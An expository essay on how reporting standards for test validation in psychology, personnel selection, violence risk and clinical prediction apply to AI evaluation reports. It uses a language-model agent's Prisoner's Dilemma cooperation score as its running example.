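# Reporting standards for validation evidence in psychological and predictive testing, and how AI evaluation reports measure up to them

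## What validation evidence is and why its reporting has standards

Validation evidence is evidence that a test score supports a stated interpretation for a stated use. A school places a pupil in an advanced class because of a mathematics score, and an employer hires an applicant because of a personality score. Both decisions rest on a prediction about later behaviour, and the people making them usually have not run the validation study, so they have to judge the prediction from the study's report. Professional bodies have therefore set out what these reports should contain, in documents such as the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the Standards), the 2018 Principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology for personnel selection, the RAGEE Statement for studies of violence risk, and TRIPOD+AI for clinical prediction models. Researchers now also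 give tests to AI systems, and readers make predictions from those scores too.

### A cooperation score of 70 per cent

Suppose a research team has an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The agent cooperates in 70 rounds. A company reads the result and concludes that the agent will keep its agreements with suppliers once deployed.

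Before accepting that conclusion, a reader needs to know what the team told the agent to do. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, instructs every model to maximise its own total points. A model that cooperates under this instruction may do so because cooperating earns it more points in that game, and it may break an agreement when breaking it earns more. The reader also needs to know who the other players were. *CoopEval* points out that games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss have no independent measure of performance, so researchers can only measure how an agent does against a particular population of agents.

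The number of games also matters. If the games are independent, 7 cooperative choices in 10 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 40 to 89 per cent, whereas 700 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 67 to 73 per cent. The games also differ from the job, which involves negotiating with suppliers in natural language. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations, but leaves open whether the pattern holds under other framings, in other games or in natural-language negotiation. Most of all, the reader needs to know whether anyone has watched agents with known scores make real agreements and counted how many they kept.

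### The basic terms

The Standards define a test broadly, as a set of tasks that elicits a sample of behaviour, together with a procedure for scoring it. The 100 games and the count of cooperative choices make up such a test. The construct is the characteristic that the test is designed to measure, here perhaps a general disposition to cooperate. The criterion is the later behaviour or event that a score is meant to predict, and researchers have to measure it separately from the test. For the company, the criterion is whether agreements with suppliers are kept. A test can at most predict its criterion, and the Standards treat each such prediction as a hypothesis that a study can check.

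Two study designs can check how scores relate to a criterion. A predictive study records scores first and the criterion later. For example, the team would score a group of agents in January, let companies deploy them, and count broken agreements until June. A concurrent study collects both at about the same time, for instance by testing agents already at work and comparing their scores with their present record. The concurrent design is quicker, but the predictive design keeps the passage of time and other features of the practical situation, so it suits cases where the goal is to predict.

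Reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated testing, tasks or raters. Low reliability limits prediction, because a score that varies randomly between testings cannot correlate strongly with anything else. But a highly reliable score may still predict nothing. An agent that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training text might cooperate in exactly 70 rounds out of 100 every time, and the company would still know little about how it would treat suppliers.

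### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association (APA) publish the Standards jointly with the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The text is free to download from their *Open Access files* page. The 2014 edition defines validity as how far theory and evidence justify interpreting test scores in a given way for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a matter of degree and applies to an interpretation of scores for a particular use. The Standards call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because no test permits interpretations that are valid for all purposes or in all situations.

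Evidence that a mathematics score places pupils in the right course does not show that a school may use the same score to evaluate teachers. The cooperation score likewise has at least three possible interpretations: it describes what the agent did in these games, it measures a general disposition, or it predicts whether the agent keeps agreements. The record of the games is enough to establish the first interpretation but not the other two. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies this framework to research with large language models (LLMs), treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation, not as a property of the instrument itself.

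Such an argument consists of separate propositions. The Standards give the example of a school that uses a mathematics test to decide who is ready for an advanced course. The school's argument depends on six propositions: certain skills are prerequisites for the course; the test covers those skills; scores generalise across sets of items; unrelated abilities such as writing do not unduly influence scores; the school can validly assess success in the course; and pupils with high scores do better in the course than pupils with low scores. The company's argument similarly depends on the propositions that keeping agreements draws on whatever produces cooperation in the games, that the games cover the relevant situations, that the score would generalise to other games, that the wording of the prompt does not determine the score, that someone can tell a kept agreement from a broken one, and that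 agents with higher scores keep more agreements. Strong evidence for one proposition does not reduce the need for evidence for the others.

Plausible rival explanations tend to be of two kinds. The first is what the Standards call construct underrepresentation, where a test misses important parts of the construct. A one-shot game, for example, misses the temptation to back out of a long contract. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores, as arithmetic skill might when the agent has to work out payoffs.

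The Standards also make a test's developer responsible for supplying evidence and a rationale for the interpretations the developer intends. A user who proposes a different interpretation must justify it, with new evidence if necessary. If the team claimed only to describe behaviour in games, the company that predicts honest dealing with suppliers must justify that prediction itself.

### Five sources of validity evidence

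The Standards list five sources of validity evidence. They avoid older labels such as "predictive validity" because they treat validity as a single concept assessed with different kinds of evidence.

Evidence from test content concerns how closely the tasks match the domain. For a cooperation test, experts on contracts could judge how well the games represent situations in which firms make and break agreements.

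Evidence from response processes concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) shows why this evidence can matter. The researchers had nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games on the same networks as an earlier experiment with humans. The model they selected reproduced the human group pattern, in which cooperation falls early and then levels off, but not the rule by which individual people adjust to what their neighbours did in the previous round. Someone who read only the group's cooperation rate would have wrongly inferred that the model also matched people's individual behaviour.

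The third source is internal structure, which is whether the parts of a test relate to one another as the construct implies. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, uses the example of a personality questionnaire whose items reflect five underlying traits in English-speaking adults. A language model can fill in the questionnaire and obtain scores, but if the items relate to the traits differently in models than in people, the same total no longer means the same thing and is less useful for prediction.

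The fourth source, relations to other variables, includes convergent evidence (scores agree with other measures of the same construct), discriminant evidence (scores agree less with measures of different constructs), and test-criterion relationships (how accurately scores predict the criterion). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the ideas of convergent and discriminant evidence to 56 AI benchmarks.

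A claim that scores predict a criterion depends on this last kind of evidence. According to the Standards, such a claim does not require evidence that the test samples a particular content domain. Content evidence alone cannot support a predictive claim, so the games' realism cannot establish that high scorers keep agreements.

At least one study of this kind exists for cooperation tests. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) scored 41 open-weight models on six games from behavioural economics and examined whether the scores predicted how teams of these models performed on scientific tasks. The researchers report that they did, and that the games ran a median of 67 times faster than the team tasks and used 38 times fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. This is far more evidence than a cooperation rate alone provides.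 But the criterion was team performance, so the result supports choosing models for such teams and is only indirectly useful to the company with its suppliers. This association could also arise if generally abler models did better at both, which is one reason to ask for discriminant evidence as well.

The fifth source of validity evidence is the consequences of testing. When a district tests only some school subjects, teachers may concentrate on those and neglect the rest. Similarly, if companies admitted only agents above a certain cooperation score, developers might train models on the games used to measure it, and scores could rise without any change in conduct. The Standards count a consequence against validity only when it results from a fault in the interpretation, such as construct underrepresentation. An employer may drop a questionnaire because applicants find it intrusive, but their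 annoyance does not make the scores less predictive.

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that even this arrangement conflates what scores mean with whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. He accepts the first four sources as evidence about meaning and calls consequences the outlier. He argues that no amount of evidence that a biology test measures biology would show that a state should require students to pass it to graduate, and that a rise in graduation rates would not show that the test measures biology. The distinction is useful for AI agents, because a sound cooperation score would not settle whether a company should let an agent sign contracts. The dispute is narrower than Cizek's phrase "fatal flaw" suggests. The Standards already treat most consequences as separate from validity, and they agree with him that a valid interpretation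 does not oblige anyone to use the test. For example, they hold that even a strong relation between test and criterion is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test for hiring.

### Conduct, reporting and appraisal

Readers learn about this evidence through reports, and published guidance on studies can do three jobs. Rules of conduct cover how researchers carry out a study, reporting guidelines cover what they write about it, and appraisal tools help readers judge how good it was. For example, a rule of conduct would require that the people who decide whether an agent broke an agreement not know the agent's test score. Under a reporting guideline, the authors would state whether they took any steps to keep the score from those people. An appraiser would judge how far knowledge of the score could have distorted the results.

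Reporting guidelines are neither design standards nor tools for appraising quality, according to *What are reporting guidelines?*, a page by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes such guidelines in health research. Likewise, the checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model, and the paper refers readers who want to assess quality to a separate tool. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) describes that tool's successor, which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The second set concerns risk of bias, meaning the potential for systematic error in the estimate of how well the model predicts. The Standards do not fit neatly into one of these categories, since they ask developers both to provide evidence and to describe how they obtained it.

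A hypothetical study shows how much the quality of reporting can differ from the quality of research. A team scores 40 agents on the cooperation games and follows them through three months of deployment. Staff who know the scores judge whether the agents break agreements, and find that six do. The team then tries every possible cut-off on the test and keeps the one that works best, which flags five of the six. It announces that the test catches 83 per cent of agents that break agreements.

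Suppose the team reports all of this. It gives the number of agents and of broken agreements, describes the search for a cut-off, and states that it set no data aside for evaluation and that nobody concealed the scores. It adds a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 97 per cent. It also states that it wrote no study protocol and did not register the study, which is all that Collins and colleagues ask on those points when neither exists. The report is candid, but the study is still poor. Because the team evaluated the cut-off on the same agents it had used to choose it, the 83 per cent is what Moons and colleagues call apparent performance, and it will probably fall with new agents. Six broken agreements are too few for a precise estimate, and staff who knew an agent's score may have let it influence their judgement of a doubtful case. The confidence interval allows only for chance,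 not for the search for a cut-off or the judges' knowledge of the scores.

If the team had published only the 83 per cent, nobody outside it could have told this study from a careful one with hundreds of agents and a cut-off fixed in advance. As the statistician Douglas Altman put it, "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done" (quoted in Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*).

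Logullo and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers had begun using the checklists to score quality, with no agreed way of doing so. One assessor might call a paper well reported if it meets 70 per cent of the items, while another might require 80 per cent, and two papers with the same percentage may omit different things. By then the TRIPOD group had published a separate scoring form, which breaks each item into narrower questions with instructions for answering them. Even that form measures only how complete a report is, so the invented study could score very well on it.

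### Three kinds of AI evaluation report

Test results for AI systems appear mainly in three kinds of report. A benchmark paper presents a set of tasks with a scoring rule and gives the results of several models. *CoopEval*, for example, reports results from 8,586 decisions per model. A system card is a developer's report, published at release, on its model's capabilities, tests and risks. In an outside evaluator's report, an organisation describes the tests it ran on a model it did not build.

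The Standards divide responsibility between a test's developer and its user, and AI evaluations assign these roles in different ways. Researchers who publish a benchmark are test developers. A company that later uses the benchmark's scores to choose an agent is a test user and must justify any new interpretation of those scores. An AI developer that writes a system card often fills both roles, since it chooses the tests and also draws the conclusion about release. An outside evaluator may also devise a test and interpret its scores, but someone else decides whether to deploy the model.

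## Who wrote the four documents, what they cover and what force they have

Committees and expert panels wrote the four documents for people who test human beings or predict what will happen to them. None of the four binds people who write AI evaluation reports. They can borrow the requirements, but how much weight each one deserves depends partly on who agreed to it and how.

### The Standards

APA published its *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques* in 1954. A committee representing AERA and the body that later became NCME prepared a counterpart for achievement tests, published in 1955. A single joint document replaced both in 1966, and new editions followed in 1974, 1985, 1999 and July 2014, according to AERA, APA, and NCME's *history of the standards*. The 2014 edition has been free to download in English and Spanish since March 2021 (AERA, 2021).

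The early editions were largely about what a test's publisher should put in writing. The 1966 edition was titled *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests and Manuals*. A manual tells users how to give a test and interpret its scores. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) compares the contents of the five joint editions. The chapter on documentation came first in 1966 and 1974. Validity took its place in 1985, and documentation is now chapter 7. Between 1966 and 2014 the book grew from 40 pages to 230, and the number of standards rose from 148 to 240, after a peak of 264 in 1999.

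The 2014 edition has 13 chapters in three parts. The first part, Foundations, covers validity, reliability and fairness. Operations covers the development, administration, scoring and documentation of tests, along with the rights and responsibilities of test takers and users. Testing Applications covers settings such as clinics, workplaces and schools. Each standard is a numbered statement of what someone should do, usually with a comment that explains it or gives examples.

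Earlier editions also ranked their standards. The 1966 and 1974 editions labelled each standard essential, very desirable or desirable, and the 1985 edition labelled each one primary, secondary or conditional. The 1999 and 2014 editions don't rank them. Their introductions tell readers to use professional judgement to decide which standards matter in a given case, and warn that a checklist can't establish whether a test is acceptable. For example, a team that describes how one agent played 100 games might reasonably say little about whether scores are stable from month to month. The same omission would be serious if a company used the score to decide which agents may sign contracts all year. This flexibility suits a book that covers everything from school examinations to clinical diagnosis, but it also allows two competent readers to disagree about whether a report complies.

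The 2014 edition of NCME's *Testing Standards* describes a tension between the use of proprietary algorithms, such as those that score essays automatically, and test users' need to evaluate them. Readers of a system card face a similar problem when the developer keeps the test tasks or the scoring model private.

The Standards get their authority first from the three associations, whose governing bodies each formally approved the 2014 edition as best practice for their members, according to NCME. Citations have added to this authority, and Zahner and colleagues note that these appear in court cases, policy documents and the technical manuals of tests. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the US federal law on schools, requires states to use assessments in ways consistent with nationally recognised professional and technical testing standards, and states use the Standards to show that they comply.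 A professional document can therefore gain some legal force when a statute or a judge relies on it. But the associations have no general power to stop a publisher from selling a test that falls short of the Standards.

### How far the revision of the Standards has come

The associations have been preparing a new edition since 2023. In January of that year, NCME asked its members what should change. About 1,700 people received the invitation and 69 gave usable answers (4 per cent). AI, machine learning and automation drew the most suggestions for new topics, with 24 comments, compared with 14 on validity. APA's comment site was open until 14 August 2023 (Ellis, 2023, *Comments Being Accepted for the 2014 Edition of the Standards*). AERA's *Standards Management Committee Seeks Nominations for the Co-Chairs and Members* (2023) reports four broad themes from that year's consultations. Two of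 the four were the role of changing technologies, including AI, and whether the Standards should give more explicit guidance on the misuse of test scores.

The associations then received nearly 200 nominations for the Joint Committee, which writes the text. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the 16 people chosen, under the co-chairs Ye Tong and Andres De Los Reyes. By April 2026 the committee was ready to present its work to members. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the conference programme, lists a joint session with AERA on the Foundations chapters, which include the one on validity. AERA and NCME promised an account of "major changes" at a second session, on the Operations chapters, which include the one on documentation. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for June described the revision as "on track for public comment in early fall".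 NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for August mentioned plans for a webinar on international perspectives on the revised text.

Public comment is an intermediate step, and the previous revisions took longer than their planners hoped or than this schedule might suggest. In March 1995, the revision committee expected to publish its edition in late 1996 or early 1997, according to Education Week's *Testing-Standards Review Likely To Address Technical Issues* (1995). It came out in 1999, after three rounds of public review and approval by all three associations. The 2014 edition took about six years from the appointment of its committee in 2008. The 2014 text applies until the associations approve a successor.

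A new edition may still offer little on tests of AI systems. The people who raised AI in NCME's survey wanted guidance on using it to write questions, assemble tests, supervise candidates online and score written answers, all for tests taken by people. NCME has also set up a task force on AI, whose name in the June message refers to "AI-Integrated Assessment", which again means tests that use AI as a tool. The task force does plan to help AI and data science professionals understand measurement principles, so some of its work may reach the people who write benchmarks.

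### The Principles

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), a division of APA, represents psychologists who study work. It first published its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* in 1975. The fifth edition appeared in 2018, and APA's Council of Representatives approved it that August. SIOP wrote this edition to be consistent with the 2014 Standards, so it uses the same definition of validity and the same five sources of evidence.

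The Principles are narrower. They cover any procedure that an employer uses to choose among people, including interviews, work samples and personality questionnaires as well as written tests. Their main readers are the psychologists who develop and validate these procedures and the employers who rely on them. The text gives continuous guidance under headings, without numbered standards, and lists what a technical report on a validation study should contain.

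This focus on one kind of decision makes the Principles useful for the company that wants to choose an agent by its cooperation score. An employer has to work out what a job demands before deciding which test might predict success in it. Similarly, the company would have to establish what dealing with suppliers involves, such as remembering terms agreed weeks earlier or refusing a better offer that would break a contract, and then ask whether the games are relevant to any of it. The analogy is limited because an employer usually chooses among people who differ from one another and will stay much the same for some time, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which the developer may replace within months.

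SIOP describes the Principles as aspirational, and they are not a statement of employment law. In the United States, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 to set out what evidence an employer needed when a hiring procedure disadvantaged a protected group. The Uniform Guidelines described their validation rules as intended to be consistent with professional standards, and named the 1974 edition of the Standards. Professional guidance therefore influenced the law, but employers were accountable to the agencies and the courts, not to SIOP.

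In January 2023 SIOP added *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection*. The recommendations concern AI that tests people, such as a program that scores applicants' recorded interviews, rather than tests of AI. SIOP holds that such a program should meet the same standards as a traditional employment test. Its scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when a person retakes the assessment, and be fair to applicants. The developer should also document the decisions made in building and checking the program. In a cooperation test, the AI system is in the applicant's place. The recommendations would apply most closely if the evaluators used a second model to score the agent's conduct, but even then only by analogy, since there is no human applicant.

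### RAGEE and the Delphi method

RAGEE (Risk Assessment Guidelines for the Evaluation of Efficacy) is the only one of the four documents limited to predictive studies of violence risk assessments. Jay Singh and colleagues published it in the journal *Law and Human Behavior*, online in 2014. A violence risk assessment is a procedure for judging how likely a person is to become violent. A clinician might rate a patient on past violence, substance use and other factors, and combine the ratings into a score or a category such as "high risk". Courts, hospitals and parole boards use the results when they decide whom to detain or release. In the studies RAGEE covers, the criterion is later violence.

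Singh and colleagues drew 130 candidate items from 279 existing checklists. They then asked 37 experts to vote on the items in four waves using the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s to collect expert judgement without a meeting. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, which gives a senior figure less opportunity to dominate than in a committee room. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, usually without names, and the experts answer again after reading it. This continues until opinions settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

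RAGEE's threshold for including an item was 75 per cent, which meant 28 votes with 37 people voting. Suppose 25 experts (68 per cent) vote in the first wave to require authors to report a certain detail, so the item fails. The organisers circulate the result, and in the next wave 29 experts (78 per cent) vote for the item, so it enters the checklist. The four who changed their minds may have met a good argument in the summary, or they may have seen that most of their colleagues were in favour and gone along with them, but the final percentage is the same in either case.

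The process left 50 items. RAGEE is meant for researchers who write up such studies, and it can also help the editors and reviewers who read them. It has no legal force, and its effect depends on whether authors choose to use it or journals ask them to.

RAGEE's subject is far from AI, but its problem resembles that of the company and its suppliers. In both cases someone scores individuals, waits, and counts harmful acts, which are fairly rare. Observers may miss some of these acts, as when a patient assaults someone but isn't arrested, or an agent breaks an agreement and the supplier doesn't notice. Unlike with patients, researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state and expose them to the same temptation.

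### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that combines several facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as a heart attack within a certain time. TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) is a checklist for reporting on these models. The first version appeared in 2015 with 37 items, counting subitems. By 2024 many researchers were building such models with machine learning, and Collins and colleagues replaced the checklist with TRIPOD+AI, which covers models built with either machine learning or older statistical methods. It has 27 main items divided into 52 subitems.

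The "AI" in TRIPOD+AI refers to how the model is built, and the model still predicts outcomes for patients. A separate extension, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of large language models in health care.

Collins and colleagues started from 65 candidate items and consulted a much larger group than the RAGEE panel. In their survey, 170 people completed the first round and 200 completed the second, so at least 30 people in the second round had not completed the first. The larger group brought in a wider range of opinion, but shifts between rounds are harder to interpret because they may reflect new people's votes rather than earlier participants changing their answers.

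Collins and colleagues say that no prediction model is ever "validated", and they prefer to speak of evaluating a model, because performance depends on where and when it is measured. Suppose a model predicts complications after an operation. At one hospital it predicts an average risk of 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of patients have complications. A second hospital treats patients who look the same on the model's inputs, but it has better aftercare and a complication rate of 5 per cent, so the model's predictions there are on average twice as high as they should be. The predictions will also become too high at the first hospital if it improves its aftercare. Each evaluation covers one setting during one period. A series of them can show how much performance varies, but it can't certify the model permanently.

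This argument goes further than the Standards, which object to calling a test valid in itself, because performance can change even when the interpretation and use stay the same. This is particularly important for AI agents, since a developer may update the model behind an agent or the company may rewrite its instructions. By autumn, a score from the spring would then describe a system that no longer exists.

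PROBAST+AI, the tool for appraising studies of prediction models, sorts its questions on development and on evaluation into the same four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For each domain, the reader answers the questions about the study and then rates the concern as low, high or unclear. The reader also judges applicability, meaning whether the study's participants, predictors and outcome match the reader's own question. For example, a flawless study of agents that negotiate over computing time might still be of little use to a company whose agents deal with suppliers.

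Missing information affects how a study is appraised. In the invented study of 40 agents, the team reported that its judges knew the test scores, so a reader using PROBAST+AI could identify a high risk of bias. If the team had not reported this, the reader would have had to answer "no information", and the risk would have been unclear. A report that discloses a flaw can therefore be rated worse on that point than one that omits it, which gives authors a reason to leave flaws out unless editors and readers treat omission as a fault.

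Many medical journals ask authors to follow TRIPOD, and some also ask for a completed checklist with the manuscript. This is the most direct enforcement that any of the four documents has, since an editor can return a paper that lacks the required information. It applies only to research submitted to those journals, so it doesn't cover a system card that a company publishes on its own website.

### What expert agreement can justify

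All four documents rest on expert consensus. A vote or a committee's approval shows that informed people thought a requirement worthwhile at the time, but not that following it improves studies or helps readers make better decisions. To show that, someone would have to compare reports written with and without the requirement, or measure what readers get wrong without it.

Some requirements hardly need such a comparison, because the reasons for them are mathematical and don't depend on a panel's vote. In the invented study, the test caught five of six agents, or 83 per cent, with a confidence interval more than 50 percentage points wide. If it had caught 50 of 60, the figure would still be 83 per cent, but the interval would run only from about 72 to 91 per cent. A reader cannot tell these results apart without the counts.

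Other requirements depend on a factual claim that an experiment could test. For example, authors should say whether the people judging the outcome knew the test scores, which is worth reporting if such knowledge changes judgements. Researchers could check this by giving two groups of judges the same records of agents' conduct and showing the scores to only one group. This would take little work for AI agents, because evaluators can keep complete logs. Still other requirements are mostly conventions, such as the request in TRIPOD+AI that the title identify the kind of study. Conventions help people find and compare papers, and agreement is nearly enough to justify them.

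Expert consensus gives a reporting requirement the least support when the panel's experience does not match the new case. The experts who voted on RAGEE knew about patients and prisoners. Their agreement is good evidence of what readers of violence studies need, but they had no reason to consider whether a report should state which version of a model was tested or whether the test's tasks had appeared in the model's training data. All four documents may therefore omit a requirement that is very important for AI. They can also include items that are important for patients but have no sensible counterpart for a language model.

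The size and make-up of the group consulted also matter. NCME's survey drew usable answers from 4 per cent of those invited, and Zahner and colleagues acknowledge that the answers did not capture the diversity of the membership. The survey was only one source of advice for the revision, and earlier committees consulted widely. Education Week counted 225 advisers to the committee working in 1995, including test publishers and advocacy groups. But publishers who help to write rules for publishers may resist requirements that would be expensive to meet. A requirement can also fail to reach a threshold such as 75 per cent because it is burdensome, even though readers would find the information useful.

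Agreement between the documents is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement within one panel, since psychologists, forensic researchers and medical statisticians work on different problems. But it shouldn't be counted as four separate findings, because some of the overlap comes from earlier documents. SIOP aligned the Principles with the Standards, and reports that two of its Fellows, Nathan Kuncel and Stephen Stark, sit on the committee now revising the Standards. Singh and colleagues took their candidate items from existing checklists, and TRIPOD+AI revises TRIPOD. The best-supported requirements for AI evaluation reports are those that appear in several of the documents and have a reason anyone can check against the AI case, such as the requirement to give counts.

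### The four documents compared

The best document for a cooperation test depends on what the test's developers claim. The Standards suit a team that publishes the games as a general measure of cooperation. The Principles are a better fit for a company that uses the scores to pick an agent for a job, because it is acting much like an employer. If researchers follow the agents and count broken agreements, RAGEE is the closest model for their report. If they then combine the score with other information to estimate each agent's probability of breaking an agreement, TRIPOD+AI is the closest match.

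| Document | Main addressees | Unit of study | Form | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Standards (2014) | Developers, publishers and users of tests | A test and the interpretation of its scores for a stated use | 240 numbered standards, with comments | Professional judgement; some indirect legal force through statutes and courts |
| The Principles (2018) | Psychologists and employers who validate or use selection procedures | A procedure for choosing people for a job | Continuous guidance under headings | Aspirational; employment law is separate |
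| RAGEE (2014) | Researchers who report violence risk studies, and their editors and reviewers | A study that compares risk assessments with later violence | Checklist of 50 items | Voluntary, unless a journal asks for it |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Researchers who report clinical prediction models, and their editors and reviewers | A study that develops or evaluates a prediction model | Checklist of 27 items with 52 subitems | Journals that require or recommend it |

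## Stating the meaning of a score and the conditions of testing

A report on a cooperation test must state what its developers take the scores to mean. Standard 1.0, the guiding principle of the validity chapter, calls for a clear statement of each intended interpretation for a specified use, with appropriate evidence. Standard 1.1 makes the developer responsible for describing the construct, the population and the use, and its comment adds the procedure for giving and scoring the test and the contexts in which people will rely on the scores. Standard 1.2 calls for a rationale that sets out the propositions the interpretation depends on and summarises the evidence on them, including findings against the interpretation.

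RAGEE and TRIPOD+AI, the checklist by Collins and colleagues, have similar requirements. RAGEE covers what a risk assessment is for, and for whom, in items 15, 16 and 18. Item 3b of TRIPOD+AI requires a description of the target population, the intended users and the model's purpose in the "care pathway", the planned course of a patient's care. Item 4 requires the study's objectives, including whether the study develops a model, evaluates one or does both.

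The idea of a care pathway is useful outside medicine because it ties a score to a particular decision. A company might use a cooperation score to choose agents for a supervised trial, or to decide which agent may sign contracts without review. If one in five agents that pass the test is unreliable, the company can accept that in a trial, where staff will catch the mistakes, but it would be a serious problem if nobody checked the contracts.

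### From "measures cooperation" to a claim that evidence can check

A paper that announces "this benchmark measures cooperation" leaves the construct open, because researchers use the word for quite different things. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) counts the rounds in which a player cooperates and divides by the number of rounds:

*cooperation rate = cooperative choices ÷ rounds played*

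The paper also reports one-shot cooperation, the share of matches that a player opens with a cooperative move. The two measures can differ widely. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so its one-shot rate is 100 per cent. But if its partner always defects, the agent cooperates in only 1 round out of 100.

Other tests are meant to measure something broader. *CoopEval* studies what it calls rational cooperation, meaning how agents pursuing their own points behave when a mechanism, such as a mediator, makes cooperation worthwhile. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest held at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, to measure "cooperative intelligence". To do well, an agent had to work out what counted as cooperation in an unfamiliar situation.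 An agent that cooperates in every round would have a perfect cooperation rate but could still do badly in that contest.

Suppose the team with the 100 games wants to help companies choose agents. It could replace its vague claim with this one:

> The score is the percentage of rounds in which an agent cooperates in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. We interpret it as a measure of the agent's disposition to treat a regular partner fairly when it could gain by not doing so. The test is for language-model agents that deal repeatedly with the same firms in English and keep a record of earlier dealings. Companies can use the score to choose agents for supervised trials with suppliers. Each agent plays with the instructions and tools it will have at work, and a program counts its choices.

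This covers everything in Standard 1.1 and is much easier to prove wrong than the original, because researchers can check what each part implies. The table lists the main propositions, each with a rival explanation of the same score.

| Proposition | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands the rules and the history of play | It misreads the payoffs or loses track of earlier moves | Questions about the game, asked outside it |
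| It treats partners fairly when exploiting them would pay | It cooperates only because the partner can retaliate | Games with a known last round |
| The wording of the game does not decide the score | It reacts to a word such as "partner" or to the story around the game | The same payoffs under several wordings |
| The games cover the main ways in which dealings with suppliers go wrong | It is willing to cooperate but cannot agree on terms or remember them | Coordination games and simulated contracts |
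| Agents with higher scores do better in supervised trials | Scores are unrelated to the trials, or general ability explains both | A predictive study that also measures ability |

Retaliation is a serious rival explanation because an agent that defects can lose far more points than it gains. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had seven language models play four games, with prompts that gave a high chance, such as 99 per cent, of another round with the same opponents. At 99 per cent, a game lasts 100 rounds on average. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, mutual defection earns each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Suppose also that the partner stops cooperating for good after one defection. An agent that always cooperates can then expect 3 × 100 = 300 points. An agent that always defects can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each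 of the other 99, or 104 in all.

An agent that cared only about its own points would therefore cooperate. With these payoffs and this partner, cooperation earns at least as many points on average as defection when the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. If both players knew that there would be only one round, the same agent would defect and earn 5 points instead of 3. The researchers chose a high probability of another round to preserve the incentives for reciprocity and retaliation, which suits a study of how cooperation develops over time. But they claim to measure fairness when unfairness would earn more points, and their games would never create that situation. This is construct underrepresentation, and adding games with a known last round would reduce it.

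Wording effects may be a case of construct-irrelevant variance. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which changing the story around a game greatly changed a model's strategy, although the payoffs stayed the same. One of these studies, by Lorè and Heydari, compared framings such as a diplomatic relation and a casual friendship. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes that before researchers call models "cooperative" or "selfish", they should check whether the conclusion holds under small changes, such as how the instructions are framed or how the history of play is formatted for the agent.

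Sensitivity to wording can be appropriate. A sensible agent might be more generous to a long-standing supplier than to a stranger, and a test of how well it adapts to relationships should detect that difference. The same variation is a nuisance in a test of a general disposition. The developer has to define the construct before anyone can tell whether the variation is relevant to it.

Misunderstanding can also lower a score. *Super-additive Cooperation* asked the models questions about matters such as the opponent's strategy, and kept these questions out of the prompts used in play so that they couldn't affect the models' choices. If an agent answers such questions wrongly, it may be defecting because it misunderstands what the other player is doing.

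The games may also miss kinds of cooperation that matter at work. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models are surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in coordination games. In one of these, Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. A company and its supplier face the same problem when they want to agree on a delivery day but prefer different days. An agent that scores well on the Prisoner's Dilemma could still fail to reach agreement, and it would be unclear whether the cause was stubbornness or poor reasoning about the other side.

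### Warnings, promises and new uses

Under Standard 1.3, a developer should also make clear when nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of the scores, or when the evidence contradicts it, and should strongly caution users. According to the comment on the standard, the warning should be specific when past experience suggests a particular misuse. A company could act on a warning such as "We have not tested whether this score predicts broken contracts. Do not use it to decide which agents may sign contracts without review." It could do little with "Results may not generalise", which would apply to almost any study.

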